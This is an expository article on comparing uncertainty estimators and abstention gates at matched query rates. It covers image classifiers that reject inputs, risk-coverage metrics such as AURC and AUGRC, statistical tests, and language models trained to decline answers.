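# Comparing Uncertainty Estimators at Equal Query Rates

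## What is compared when query rates are equal

Many machine-learning systems can do something other than answer when an input looks hard. A classifier can pass a chest X-ray to a radiologist, a language model can decline a question or search for a document first, and a robot can ask a person for its next movement. To decide when to do this, a system can use an *uncertainty estimator*, a rule that gives each input or state a score meant to rise with the chance of error. Researchers usually compare estimators by attaching each to the same system and measuring how well the system then performs. But a system that asks for help more often usually performs better, even if it asks at the wrong times. A fair test therefore gives the system the same amount of help with each estimator and varies only when the help comes.

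The *agent* is the system whose answers are in doubt. A *query* is any request it makes for outside input, such as an expert's action, a person's answer, a retrieval or a call to a stronger model, and the *expert* is whatever supplies the reply. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, with or without passing the case to someone else. The *gate* is the rule, usually a threshold, for deciding from an uncertainty score whether to query. The *query rate* is the share of inputs, or of time steps, on which the agent queries. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the agent answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Each threshold produces one pair of query rate and performance, called an *operating point*. Moving the threshold traces a curve, and work on image classifiers often reports the area under it.

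The theory of when to abstain goes back to Chow, who in 1970 assigned a loss to each rejection and minimized the total loss. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) consider two other formulations alongside his. The first maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk under a cap, and the second minimizes selective risk while guaranteeing a minimum coverage. A *matched-rate comparison*, which tests methods at the same query rate, compares them under the second formulation. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations have the same kind of solution, which accepts an input if its expected error is below some threshold, rejects it if the error is above, and chooses at random with a set probability if the two are equal.

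A gate therefore uses only the order in which an estimator ranks the inputs. Scores between 0 and 1 and scores between 3 and 400 lead to the same decisions if they rank the inputs identically and each has its own threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling a model's confidence to agree better with observed accuracy has little effect on abstention, because a monotone rescaling rarely changes the order. If a score takes only five or six distinct values, there may be no threshold that gives a query rate of exactly 20%, in which case the experimenter has to choose at random among tied inputs.

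### A worked example

Suppose an agent is right on 800 of 1,000 test inputs and may query on 200 of the 1,000, a query rate of 20%. The 200 inputs that estimator A scores as most uncertain include 120 of the agent's 200 errors. Estimator B's top 200 include 90 errors. A random choice of 200 inputs would include 40 on average, since the agent is wrong on a fifth of all inputs.

If the agent abstains when it queries, it answers the other 800 inputs. With A, 80 of those answers are wrong, a selective risk of 10%. With B, 110 are wrong (13.75%), and with random choice, 160 are wrong (20%, the same as before). If an expert who is always right answers the queries instead, the accuracy over all 1,000 inputs is 92% with A, 89% with B and 84% with random choice. On this evidence, A is the better estimator. If B's threshold is then lowered until the agent queries on 400 inputs, those inputs could include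 140 errors.

| Gate | Query rate (share of inputs) | Errors among queried inputs | Selective risk | Accuracy with a perfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 40 of 200 | 20% | 84% |
| B | 20% | 90 of 200 | 13.75% | 89% |
| A | 20% | 120 of 200 | 10% | 92% |
| Random | 40% | 80 of 400 | 20% | 88% |
| B | 40% | 140 of 400 | 10% | 94% |

Comparing only A's row with B's last row would misleadingly favor B, 94% to 92%. B's ordering of the inputs has not changed, but the agent has made twice as many queries. The first 200 uncovered 90 errors and the second 200 uncovered 50. After A's first 200 queries, 80 errors remain among 800 inputs, so another 200 chosen at random would uncover about 20 of them and bring A's total to about 140, the same as B's. Selective risk is also misleading here, because it is 10% for both estimators even though the agent answers 800 inputs with A and only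 600 with B.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), 0.05% against 8%, but the second has the higher overall accuracy, 72% against 4.95%. Neither measure shows which model abstains on the right questions, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues add that abstaining at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. In the worked example, random abstention on 20% of inputs cuts that rate from 20% to 16% but leaves the selective risk unchanged.

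### The accuracy identity

Counting the agent's errors is enough when the expert is perfect. For experts who make mistakes there is a more general formula. At query rate *b*,

accuracy = unaided accuracy + *b* × mean over the queried inputs of (expert correct − agent correct),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is bookkeeping: on inputs without a query nothing changes, and on each queried input the expert's result replaces the agent's. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove it for models that hand some predictions to a human. They treat the handover like a treatment in a medical trial, so that the mean in the formula is the average effect of the treatment on those who received it.

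With A and a perfect expert, the agent alone would have been right on 80 of the 200 queried inputs, so each query corrects 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 errors on average, and total accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%. With B at the 40% rate, each query corrects only 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 errors on average, but total accuracy is higher, at 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 94%, because *b* is larger. Palomba and colleagues make this point about their own field, where the usual measure is the rise in total accuracy. That rise depends on both the average effect of a handover and the number of handovers, and dividing it by the share deferred gives the average effect.

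Matching the query rates fixes *b*. If both gates are also used with the same agent on the same inputs, the unaided accuracy is fixed too. The mean can still differ between the gates, and it depends on the expert as much as on the agent. Suppose the expert is right on 70% of the inputs queried under A but on 90% of those queried under B. The means are now 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 and 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, so A ends at 86% and B at 87%, even though A's queries contain 30 more of the agent's errors. This can happen with an ordinary expert, because a photograph too blurred for the agent may be too blurred for a person as well.

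The mean can also fall below zero. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring methods on a data set of galaxy images, on which the model is better than the human. For the most accurate of these methods, handing images to the human had a negative estimated effect once the target coverage fell below 70%, and more queries then meant lower accuracy.

Computing the mean requires knowing what the agent would have answered on the inputs where it queried. This is easy with a fixed test set. Where those answers are missing, Palomba and colleagues can estimate the effect of a query only for inputs close to the threshold, by comparing outcomes just above and just below it, and only if nothing else changes abruptly there. The problem is harder when an agent acts over many steps. In such a *closed loop*, each query changes the states the agent encounters next, so two gates soon receive different inputs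 and there is no common set over which to compute the mean.

### Ranking errors, choosing useful queries, running a good system

A result such as "92% against 89% at a 20% query rate" can support different claims, and papers do not always separate them. The narrowest claim is that the estimator ranks the inputs the agent gets wrong as more uncertain than those it gets right. Selective risk at equal coverage tests this, provided that the agent is the same. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), which studies language models that look up documents when unsure, compares models of several sizes. It ranks questions by uncertainty and scores the answers each model gives without any lookup. At equal coverage the larger models score higher, and the paper takes this as a sign that they produce more reliable uncertainty estimates as well as better answers. The scores cannot show that the estimates are more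 reliable, because a model that is right on 80% of questions would beat one that is right on 60% at every coverage even if both ordered their questions at random.

Choosing useful queries is a different aim from finding errors, because a query doesn't help if the expert gets the input wrong too. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the best possible rule for a small image classifier that can call a larger one. The rule defers when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than a set penalty for the call. The smaller model's confidence estimates only its own chance of being right. The paper shows that this confidence is enough when it ranks inputs for deferral in the same order as the difference between the two chances, for instance when the larger model is equally likely to err on every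 input.

They then break that condition. The small model learns all the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the larger model trains on every dog picture but only 4% or 2% of the rest. A gate based on the small model's confidence sends the larger model pictures of other things, which it classifies less accurately than the agent does. A gate that also uses the larger model's confidence defers mainly dog pictures and reaches higher accuracy at the same deferral rates. When the larger model has trained on everything, the two gates perform about equally. One could therefore run both experiments with the same estimator, agent and query rate, and reach opposite conclusions about whether low confidence makes a good gate.

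The broadest aim is a good whole system, so the agent itself may change. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the classifier together with the rule for deferring. They show why with a small example in which the data come from two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier is linear. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and is likely to fit neither. If it is trained to work with the expert, it can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well. It may then perform poorly on its own, but the combined system is better.

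Comparing whole systems at equal query rates is legitimate, but the winner may not have the better estimator. For example, a system's agent might be right on 850 of the 1,000 inputs, and its 200 queries, answered by a perfect expert, might include 75 of its 150 errors. This system reaches 92.5% and beats A's 92%, although its queries catch half of its errors and A's catch 60%. For language models, Zhang and colleagues split the risk at equal coverage into a part due to better answers and a part due to better-placed abstentions. Neither part includes the computation the estimate requires, which matters if one score is produced along with the answer and another takes ten more runs of the model.

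### The random baseline and the oracle bound

A difference of three points between A and B is hard to judge without knowing how much of the gain comes from getting help at all, regardless of which inputs are queried. The *rate-matched random baseline* is a gate that queries at random at the same rate as the method under test. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which is to query each item with probability *b*/*T*, where *T* is the number of items in the stream and *b* is the *query budget* (the number of queries allowed). This matches the budget only on average. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 200 queries, the standard deviation is about 13 queries, so the *realised rate* (the rate observed in the test) will often be off by a percentage point or more. Drawing exactly 200 inputs removes this variation, but the number of errors among them still varies by about five from draw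 to draw, so it is better to use several draws.

The identity implies that, on a fixed test set, the accuracy of a gate that queries at random lies, on average, on the straight line between never querying and always querying. If the expert's overall accuracy is no higher than the agent's, random queries gain nothing on average at any query rate. Accuracy above the line is evidence that a gate chooses well when to query. In one game-playing agent, however, gates that used uncertainty did worse than a random gate.

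Matching the baseline's query rate takes some care. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) compares a learned gate that calls a language model at a rate of 8.9% with random and periodic calls at 5%. The learned gate missed 3.2% of the events, while the random and periodic calls caught almost none. The gap would probably remain at equal rates, but the learned gate had the advantage of extra calls. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, did match the number of calls. In their system, a fast model plays text-based games, and a large language model takes over for up to two moves when the fast model is about to repeat an action for the third time in the same observed state. On a navigation game, this solved 99% of tasks with 4.50 language-model moves per task, against 74% with 4.63 for random takeovers. On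 a cooking game, it solved 86% with 4.20 moves, against 75% with 4.21. On household tasks, neither attempt at a random baseline matched the number of calls within the 10% tolerance they had set.

Even when query rates are successfully matched, the match depends on the unit. In the navigation game, the random runs lasted 44 moves on average and the others 22. The two policies used the language model equally often per task, but the random policy used it on about 11% of moves and the other on about 20%. A random baseline matched per move would have had more help, and these runs don't show how much of the gap that would have closed. The random gate also handed back control after a single move, so Yu and colleagues describe the test as one of the complete policy, not of the trigger alone.

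The *oracle upper bound*, at the other end of the scale, is the result of gating with advance knowledge of which answers will be wrong. For abstention, Rabanser and Papernot write it as a function of the agent's full accuracy *a* and the coverage *c*, with selective accuracy equal to 1 when *c* is at most *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. In the worked example, the oracle abstains on exactly the 200 errors at 80% coverage, so its selective risk is zero. At 90% coverage it must accept 100 errors, and its selective accuracy falls to 89%. With a perfect expert and a 20% query rate, the oracle scores 100% and random choice 84%, so A covers half of the distance between them and B slightly less than a third. With a fallible expert, the oracle queries where the agent is wrong and the expert is right, and its score can be well below 100%.

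We should not expect any real gate to reach this bound. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to several sources, including poor ranking, labels that no one could predict from the input, and the limits of the classifier itself. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for routers, which choose the language model that will answer each prompt. The 21 methods it tested have about the same accuracy, far below the oracle, which the paper attributes to routers having to predict which model will be right before any model has tried the task. The bound can also be too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) points out that oracles computed from sample averages suffer from the "optimizer's curse", because picking the best of several noisy results favors those that noise has inflated. If agent and expert each have an independent 50% chance of being right on some input, at least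 one of them is right in 75% of runs, but a gate that must choose beforehand cannot do better than 50%.

A method's standing between the two limits also depends on which baseline is used as the lower limit. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods over 21 data sets and 33 models, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages: 48.79 for a random choice of model, 68.01 for the best single model, 71.94 for the best router and 91.64 for an oracle that knows every outcome. The best router covers 54% of the distance to the oracle when measured from random choice, but 17% when measured from the best single model. For a gate, the fixed alternatives are never querying and, where the budget allows, always querying. A gate can beat random querying at the same rate and still do worse than one of these alternatives.

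## Image classifiers that reject inputs

The simplest way to compare uncertainty estimators at equal query rates is to run one frozen image classifier once over a fixed test set and store each prediction with every estimator's score. The classifier then makes the same errors under every estimator, and rejecting one image does not affect the next. A rejection counts as a query here, so the query rate is the share of images rejected, or one minus the coverage.

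*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports such a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 708 of the 10,000 test images wrong. The paper compares five scores. Three use a single signal: the highest class probability; the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes; and the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. The other two are logistic regressions, one combining the highest probability with entropy and the other combining all three signals.

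To trace a *risk-coverage curve*, one sorts the images from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and records the error rate among those accepted so far. Every score gives the same right-hand end, 7.08% at full coverage. Elsewhere the curves differ, as these counts of accepted errors show. (The last row is arithmetic from the error rate.)

| Score | 50% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% |
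|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Probability and entropy | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| All three signals | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |
| Distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| Random rejection (expected) | 354 | 496 | 566 | 637 |

Probability and entropy have different scales but order the images almost identically (their rank correlation rounds to 1.000), so they give almost the same curve. When read as a probability of error, the three-signal score agreed slightly better with the observed error rates than the two-signal score did, but it ordered the images worse. Adding the distance signal quadrupled the number of accepted errors at 50% coverage but added only four or five at 90%, so the two methods would have looked equal if compared only at 90%.

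### Reaching the same rate

With stored scores, an exact match is easy. Cutting the sorted test images after the 9,000th gives 90% coverage for any score, and it uses no labels. Ties are the one complication, and the usual formula for the area under the curve assumes that there are none, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out. For the random choice among tied inputs, Franc and colleagues set the probability of accepting each one to

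(target coverage − share of inputs below the threshold) / (share of inputs at the threshold),

where the scores measure uncertainty. Suppose 750 of 1,000 inputs fall below the threshold, 100 sit exactly on it, and the target is 800. Each tied input then has a one-half chance of acceptance. If 30 of the 100 are errors, this lets in 15 of them on average, whereas keeping the tied inputs in file order could let in anything from 0 to 30. Gogulapati computes areas with the average over random orders, which removes the accident of file order altogether.

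A deployed system can't sort its future inputs, so it needs a threshold chosen beforehand on other data, and its realised rate will miss the target. Gogulapati chose thresholds on 1,000 calibration images to cap the error rate rather than to fix coverage, but coverage drifts in the same way. For the three-signal score, one threshold accepted 79.9% of the calibration images and 80.6% of the test images, and another accepted 92.9% and 93.75% respectively. Sampling alone accounts for drift of this size. With a target of 80%, the realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 calibration images and about 2.5 for 250. The miss can be much larger if the new images come from a different source.

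Small differences in coverage matter when the methods are close. Between 80% and 90% coverage, the entropy gate accepted another 1,000 images, of which 183 were errors, or about 18 for each point of coverage. At 90%, it made five fewer errors than the three-signal score, so a mismatch of 0.3 points could have hidden or doubled its lead. Thresholds for two scores drift separately, so two gates that both aim for 90% may accept 89% and 91%. It therefore makes sense to report the realised rates as a test of the thresholds, and to compare the estimators by accepting the same number of top-ranked images from each.

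Equal counts do not fully ensure a fair comparison if a method uses two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) studies classifiers that check separately whether an image resembles the training data and whether the prediction is likely to be right. Several pairs of thresholds can then give the same coverage while accepting different sets of images. The paper's area measure uses the most favorable outcome, which the paper describes as an optimistic bound, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The paper also finds that using two scores changes how methods rank. Some of the gain from a second score may come from choosing among accepted sets, which a method with one score cannot do. Choosing the pair of thresholds on separate data would remove this advantage.

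### The inputs on which two gates disagree

Suppose gates A and B each query *k* of *N* inputs and have *s* of those queries in common. Then A queries *k* − *s* inputs that B skips, and B queries *k* − *s* inputs that A skips. These two numbers have to be equal because the query rates are. On every other input the gates make the same decision, so any errors there cancel in the comparison. What remains is

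selective risk of B − selective risk of A = (errors only A queries − errors only B queries) / (*N* − *k*).

In the worked example above, A's 200 queries included 120 errors and B's included 90, a difference in selective risk of 3.75 points. That result is compatible with very different amounts of overlap:

| Queries in common | Errors only A queries | Errors only B queries | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
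| 170 of 200 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.000000002 |
| 130 of 200 | 40 of 70 | 10 of 70 | 0.00002 |
| 20 of 200 | 110 of 180 | 80 of 180 | 0.035 |

The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the errors that one gate queried and the other missed, and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The difference is 30 errors in every row, but a split of 30 to 0 is far stronger evidence that the gates differ than a split of 110 to 80. A test that treated the two sets of 800 answers as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.02 in all three cases. A paper can give readers the information they need by stating in one line how many queries the gates shared and how many errors each caught alone.

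The same cancellation works when an expert answers the queries. The difference in accuracy is then the sum of (expert correct − agent correct) over the inputs only A queried, minus the same sum over the inputs only B queried, all divided by *N*. Because the expert can be wrong where the agent was right, the coin-toss test has to count gains and losses in the final answers rather than caught errors.

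A paired bootstrap makes a similar comparison over a whole curve. Gogulapati drew 2,000 random resamples of the test images and on each one computed every score's *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. All the scores were computed on the same resamples, so an unusually hard or easy draw affected them all. Entropy led highest probability by 0.0003, with a 95% interval from −0.00002 to 0.0007, so the test does not show a difference between them. Adding distance to the two-signal score lowered AUROC by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. Gogulapati trained the network only once, so these intervals account for variation in the test images but not between training runs. Both tests also assume that inputs are independent, but successive decisions by one robot are not.

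### One number for the whole curve

Since the better gate can depend on the coverage, many papers report an area instead of a point. The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is

AURC = (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ), with *n* = *N*,

where *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident answers. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Lower is better.

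In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to how this average treats confident errors. An error at position *j* in the order raises *R*ₖ by 1/*k* for every *k* from *j* to *N*. It therefore adds (1/*N*) × (1/*j* + 1/(*j*+1) + … + 1/*N*) to the average. This amount rises steeply toward the top of the order because the first few error rates have small denominators.

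They propose replacing selective risk with *generalized risk*, the share of all inputs that are both answered and wrong. The denominator is now always *N*. Their measure AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is thus the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. An error at position *j* contributes (*N* − *j* + 1)/*N*², which falls in a straight line. For 1,000 inputs the contributions, in thousandths, are:

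| Position of the error | In AURC | In AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 (least confident) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Moving one error from the middle of the order to the top doubles its weight in AUGRC and multiplies it by almost eleven in AURC.

Generalized risk is selective risk times coverage, so at any single coverage both risks rank two gates the same way. AURC and AUGRC average these risks over coverage. If one gate has lower risk at every coverage, both its AURC and AUGRC are lower. The two metrics can rank the gates differently only if the gates' risk curves cross, which means that the better gate depends on the query rate.

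There is a case for the heavier weights. Gogulapati remarks that a few confident mistakes are the errors most worth avoiding in a deployed system, and a user who plans to accept only the safest 5% of answers should care a great deal about an error among them. Traub and colleagues reply, in effect, that a summary metric should at least improve when the quantities it summarizes improve. In a toy case with 20 predictions, they construct two scores with equal accuracy and AUROC but different AURC, and a third with lower accuracy and AUROC than the first but better AURC.

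Traub and colleagues also found a real case on CIFAR-10. They compared Deep Gamblers, which trains the network to produce a separate score for abstaining, with a method based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and takes the entropy of the averaged prediction. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the dropout method scored better on AURC because Deep Gamblers made a few confident errors. Four of its 446 errors fell within roughly the most confident 27% of images. Traub and colleagues found images with ambiguous or plainly wrong labels among the most confident errors, so AURC can give the most weight to the test images with the least reliable labels.

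### How much the rankings changed

To see whether the choice of area matters in general, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by both measures on six image data sets, including animal photographs from camera traps, tissue slides and house numbers. They averaged most results over five training runs, drew 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, and ordered the methods by average rank. The top three methods changed with the measure on five of the six data sets. Paired Wilcoxon tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, indicated that the ranking under each measure was stable.

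The headline result overstates the effect of the measure itself. Some methods have settings that must be chosen on validation data, and the main analysis chose them separately for each measure. A method could therefore change rank because the two measures were applied to different networks. On BREEDS, a set of photographs drawn from ImageNet, the entropy score of a network trained with Deep Gamblers came 7th by AURC and 2nd by AUGRC. When the settings chosen using AUGRC were used for both, it came joint 1st by AURC and 2nd by AUGRC. The supplementary rankings with shared settings use the original test sets instead of bootstrap samples. In these, the same three methods lead under both measures on four of the six data sets. The exceptions are CIFAR-10, where the Deep Gamblers score rises from 8th to 3rd, and the house numbers.

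Ranks also do not show how close the methods are. With shared settings, dropout entropy falls from 5th to 9th on BREEDS, but the AUGRC values in 4th and 9th place are 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference of under 2%. The significance tests do not help much because they treat bootstrap samples as the observations. An experimenter can draw any number of these samples, so even a negligible difference will eventually become significant. The definition of AUGRC and the CIFAR-10 example are stronger evidence for the metric than the number of rankings that changed.

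### Accuracy and ranking in the same area

AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC. Draw one test input at random to set the threshold, and then draw another and see whether it is an undetected error, meaning that it is wrong and at least as confident as the first. Write *acc* for the classifier's accuracy. With probability (1 − acc)² both inputs are wrong, and the second then ranks above the first half of the time. With probability acc·(1 − acc) the threshold input is right and the other wrong, and the wrong one then ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive:

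AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.15 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.044. A second classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.0275. The second classifier's lower AUGRC is much better, although its confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions less well. The first would need an AUROC of about 0.95 to match it.

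An area under the curve can therefore isolate the effect of the estimator only when both methods use the same classifier. Then the last term is the same for both, the difference in AUGRC is acc·(1 − acc) times the difference in AUROC, and AUGRC and AUROC must rank the methods identically. In Gogulapati's test, the formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.0076 for entropy and 0.0103 for the three-signal score, which is 36% higher. The AURC values are 0.0086 and 0.0136, a 58% increase. AUGRC and AURC both favor entropy, but AURC puts it further ahead because the errors that the distance signal lets through are confident ones.

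Traub and colleagues compare 13 scores that do not all come from the same classifier. Dropout averages many predictions and Deep Gamblers changes the training, so both can change the classifier's answers as well as its confidence. Traub and colleagues are therefore comparing complete systems, as they intended, rather than estimators alone.

Several papers have tried to remove the effect of accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies identifying molecules from mass spectra, where the model's first choice is right only about 13% of the time. It rescales AURC so that 0 stands for the oracle and 1 for random rejection. The best score reached 0.35, while a distance score reached 0.98 and was therefore close to useless. When the scores share a model, this rescaling makes the numbers easier to read without changing any ranking. It is less safe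 for comparing different models. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that even AURC minus its oracle value still varies with accuracy, and the rescaled version keeps AURC's heavy weights on confident errors. Reporting AUROC and accuracy separately avoids mixing error detection with accuracy, although a more accurate classifier may have only the hardest errors left to detect. The same difficulty arises when language models give different answers.

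### Small test sets and pooled folds

The steep weights also make AURC hard to estimate from few inputs. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show that, in the whole population, AURC is the average loss with each input weighted by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1, so AURC differs from the classifier's overall risk only in how much each input counts. By this formula, the most confident tenth of inputs carries 33% of the total weight. The weight grows without limit as *G* approaches 1, but in a sample of *n* inputs it cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, or about 7.5 for 1,000 inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is biased in general but converges to the population value as the sample grows.

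In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of two. Each system classified cell images as normal or abnormal and could refer doubtful ones to a specialist. Using five-fold cross-validation on 917 images, they trained five versions of each system and tested each version on a different fifth of the images. The size of the ensemble's advantage depended on how they combined the results. The mean AURC over the five folds was 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022, about half as much, for the ensemble. When they pooled all 917 predictions into one curve, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0020, so the ensemble's AURC was little more than a quarter of the single network's.

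This happens because of the thresholds. Albzour and Lam adjusted the networks' confidence with a temperature, a number that rescales a network's outputs, and used a separate one for each fold. For the single network, this doesn't change how images rank by confidence within a fold, but it changes how they rank against images from other folds. A pooled curve applies one threshold to five differently scaled networks, so at 50% coverage overall, one fold's network might answer 40% of its images and another's 60%. Averaging the folds' areas compares the systems at equal coverage within each fold, so Albzour and Lam are right to base their tests on the fold values.

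Even those rest on few errors. A fold holds about 183 images, and a mistake on the most confident of them would add about 0.03 to that fold's AURC, more than six times the single network's mean. The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.028, but Albzour and Lam advise caution because the folds share most of their training data. By chance alone, one method or the other would win all five folds one time in 16. The claim that the ensemble answers 72.8% of images before its first error, against 18.3% for the single network, depends on where one image falls in each confidence ranking.

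The comparison also doesn't isolate the confidence score, because the two systems give different answers. The ensemble made fewer errors than the network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10), which is the more serious mistake in cancer screening. An area based on error counts can't reflect this difference. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems have equal AURC whenever their errors fall at the same positions in the confidence ranking, however much those errors differ in severity.

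### Who is rejected at equal coverage

The discordant inputs may also come from different kinds of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on three image and two text datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube yet. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, and tracked coverage and accuracy separately for each group.

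Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers rejected more inputs, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair color, that group's accuracy fell as rejections increased. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

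To measure the disparity, they compared each gate with a reference matched on both coverage and risk. At each threshold, the reference gives exactly as many right and wrong answers as the real gate, but draws them at random from all the classifier's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. The two therefore have identical average risk-coverage curves, and AURC, AUGRC and selective risk at any coverage are the same for both. Yet the real gates did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group, both with softmax confidence and with Monte Carlo dropout.

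Their analysis explains how rejection can lower a group's accuracy. An answer's margin is its confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A gate first rejects the answers with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins form a symmetric bell curve centered below zero, its wrong answers tend to be more confident than its right ones, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. This is roughly what happens on CelebA, where the classifier is right on less than half of the worst group.

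Changing the training objective can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues also trained networks to minimize the loss on whichever group was doing worst, which brought the groups' initial accuracies closer together. Rejection then helped the worst group at about the same pace as the reference, with small gaps left on two of the image collections. The method requires group labels during training, and these are often missing. Checking for the problem requires them only on the test set, where one can report coverage and selective risk by group at the matched rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group could also equalize coverage, but the gate would then need each person's group label for every decision.

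## Language models that decline to answer

The image classifiers gave a prediction and a score for every input, so an experimenter could set any coverage by moving a threshold. Language models can also be trained to abstain by generating "I don't know" as an answer. Such a model has no score to threshold, and its developers learn its coverage only after training. Zhang and colleagues compare such models with *selective answering*, in which a model answers every question and a separate filter withholds the answers with the lowest confidence. Each abstention again counts as a query, and the query rate is the number of queries per question.

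The main example of abstention training in *Comparing Uncertainty Estimators at Equal Query Rates* is the method from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model attempts each training question several times. A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. Training then makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely.

### The hidden value of an abstention

Work on abstention training often reports accuracy, the hallucination rate, or accuracy minus the hallucination rate, each as a share of all questions. Each metric is equivalent to scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention some value *v*. Accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer (*v* = 0), and the hallucination rate treats it as a right answer (*v* = 1). Accuracy minus the hallucination rate gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is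 equivalent to *v* = 1/2.

Abstaining raises the expected score only if the answer's probability of being right, *p*, is below *v*. A model can therefore maximize its accuracy by never abstaining and minimize its hallucination rate by always abstaining. To maximize accuracy minus hallucination rate, it should abstain when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

For the hypothetical pair in the opening section (5% answered with 99% right, 80% answered with 90% right), accuracy minus hallucination rate is 4.9 points for the cautious model and 64 for the other. If an abstention is worth *v* of a right answer, the scores are 4.95 + 95*v* and 72 + 20*v*, so the cautious model is preferable only when *v* is above 0.894.

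On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. *KGHaluBench* treats the equal accuracy as a sign of equally broad knowledge, but Llama might have been able to answer some of the questions it declined.

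One remedy is to state the value of an abstention explicitly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so τ serves as *v*. Wei and colleagues recalculated their scores with abstentions worth the equivalent of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and TruthRL beat four simpler methods each time. Testing several values makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the models still had different coverages.

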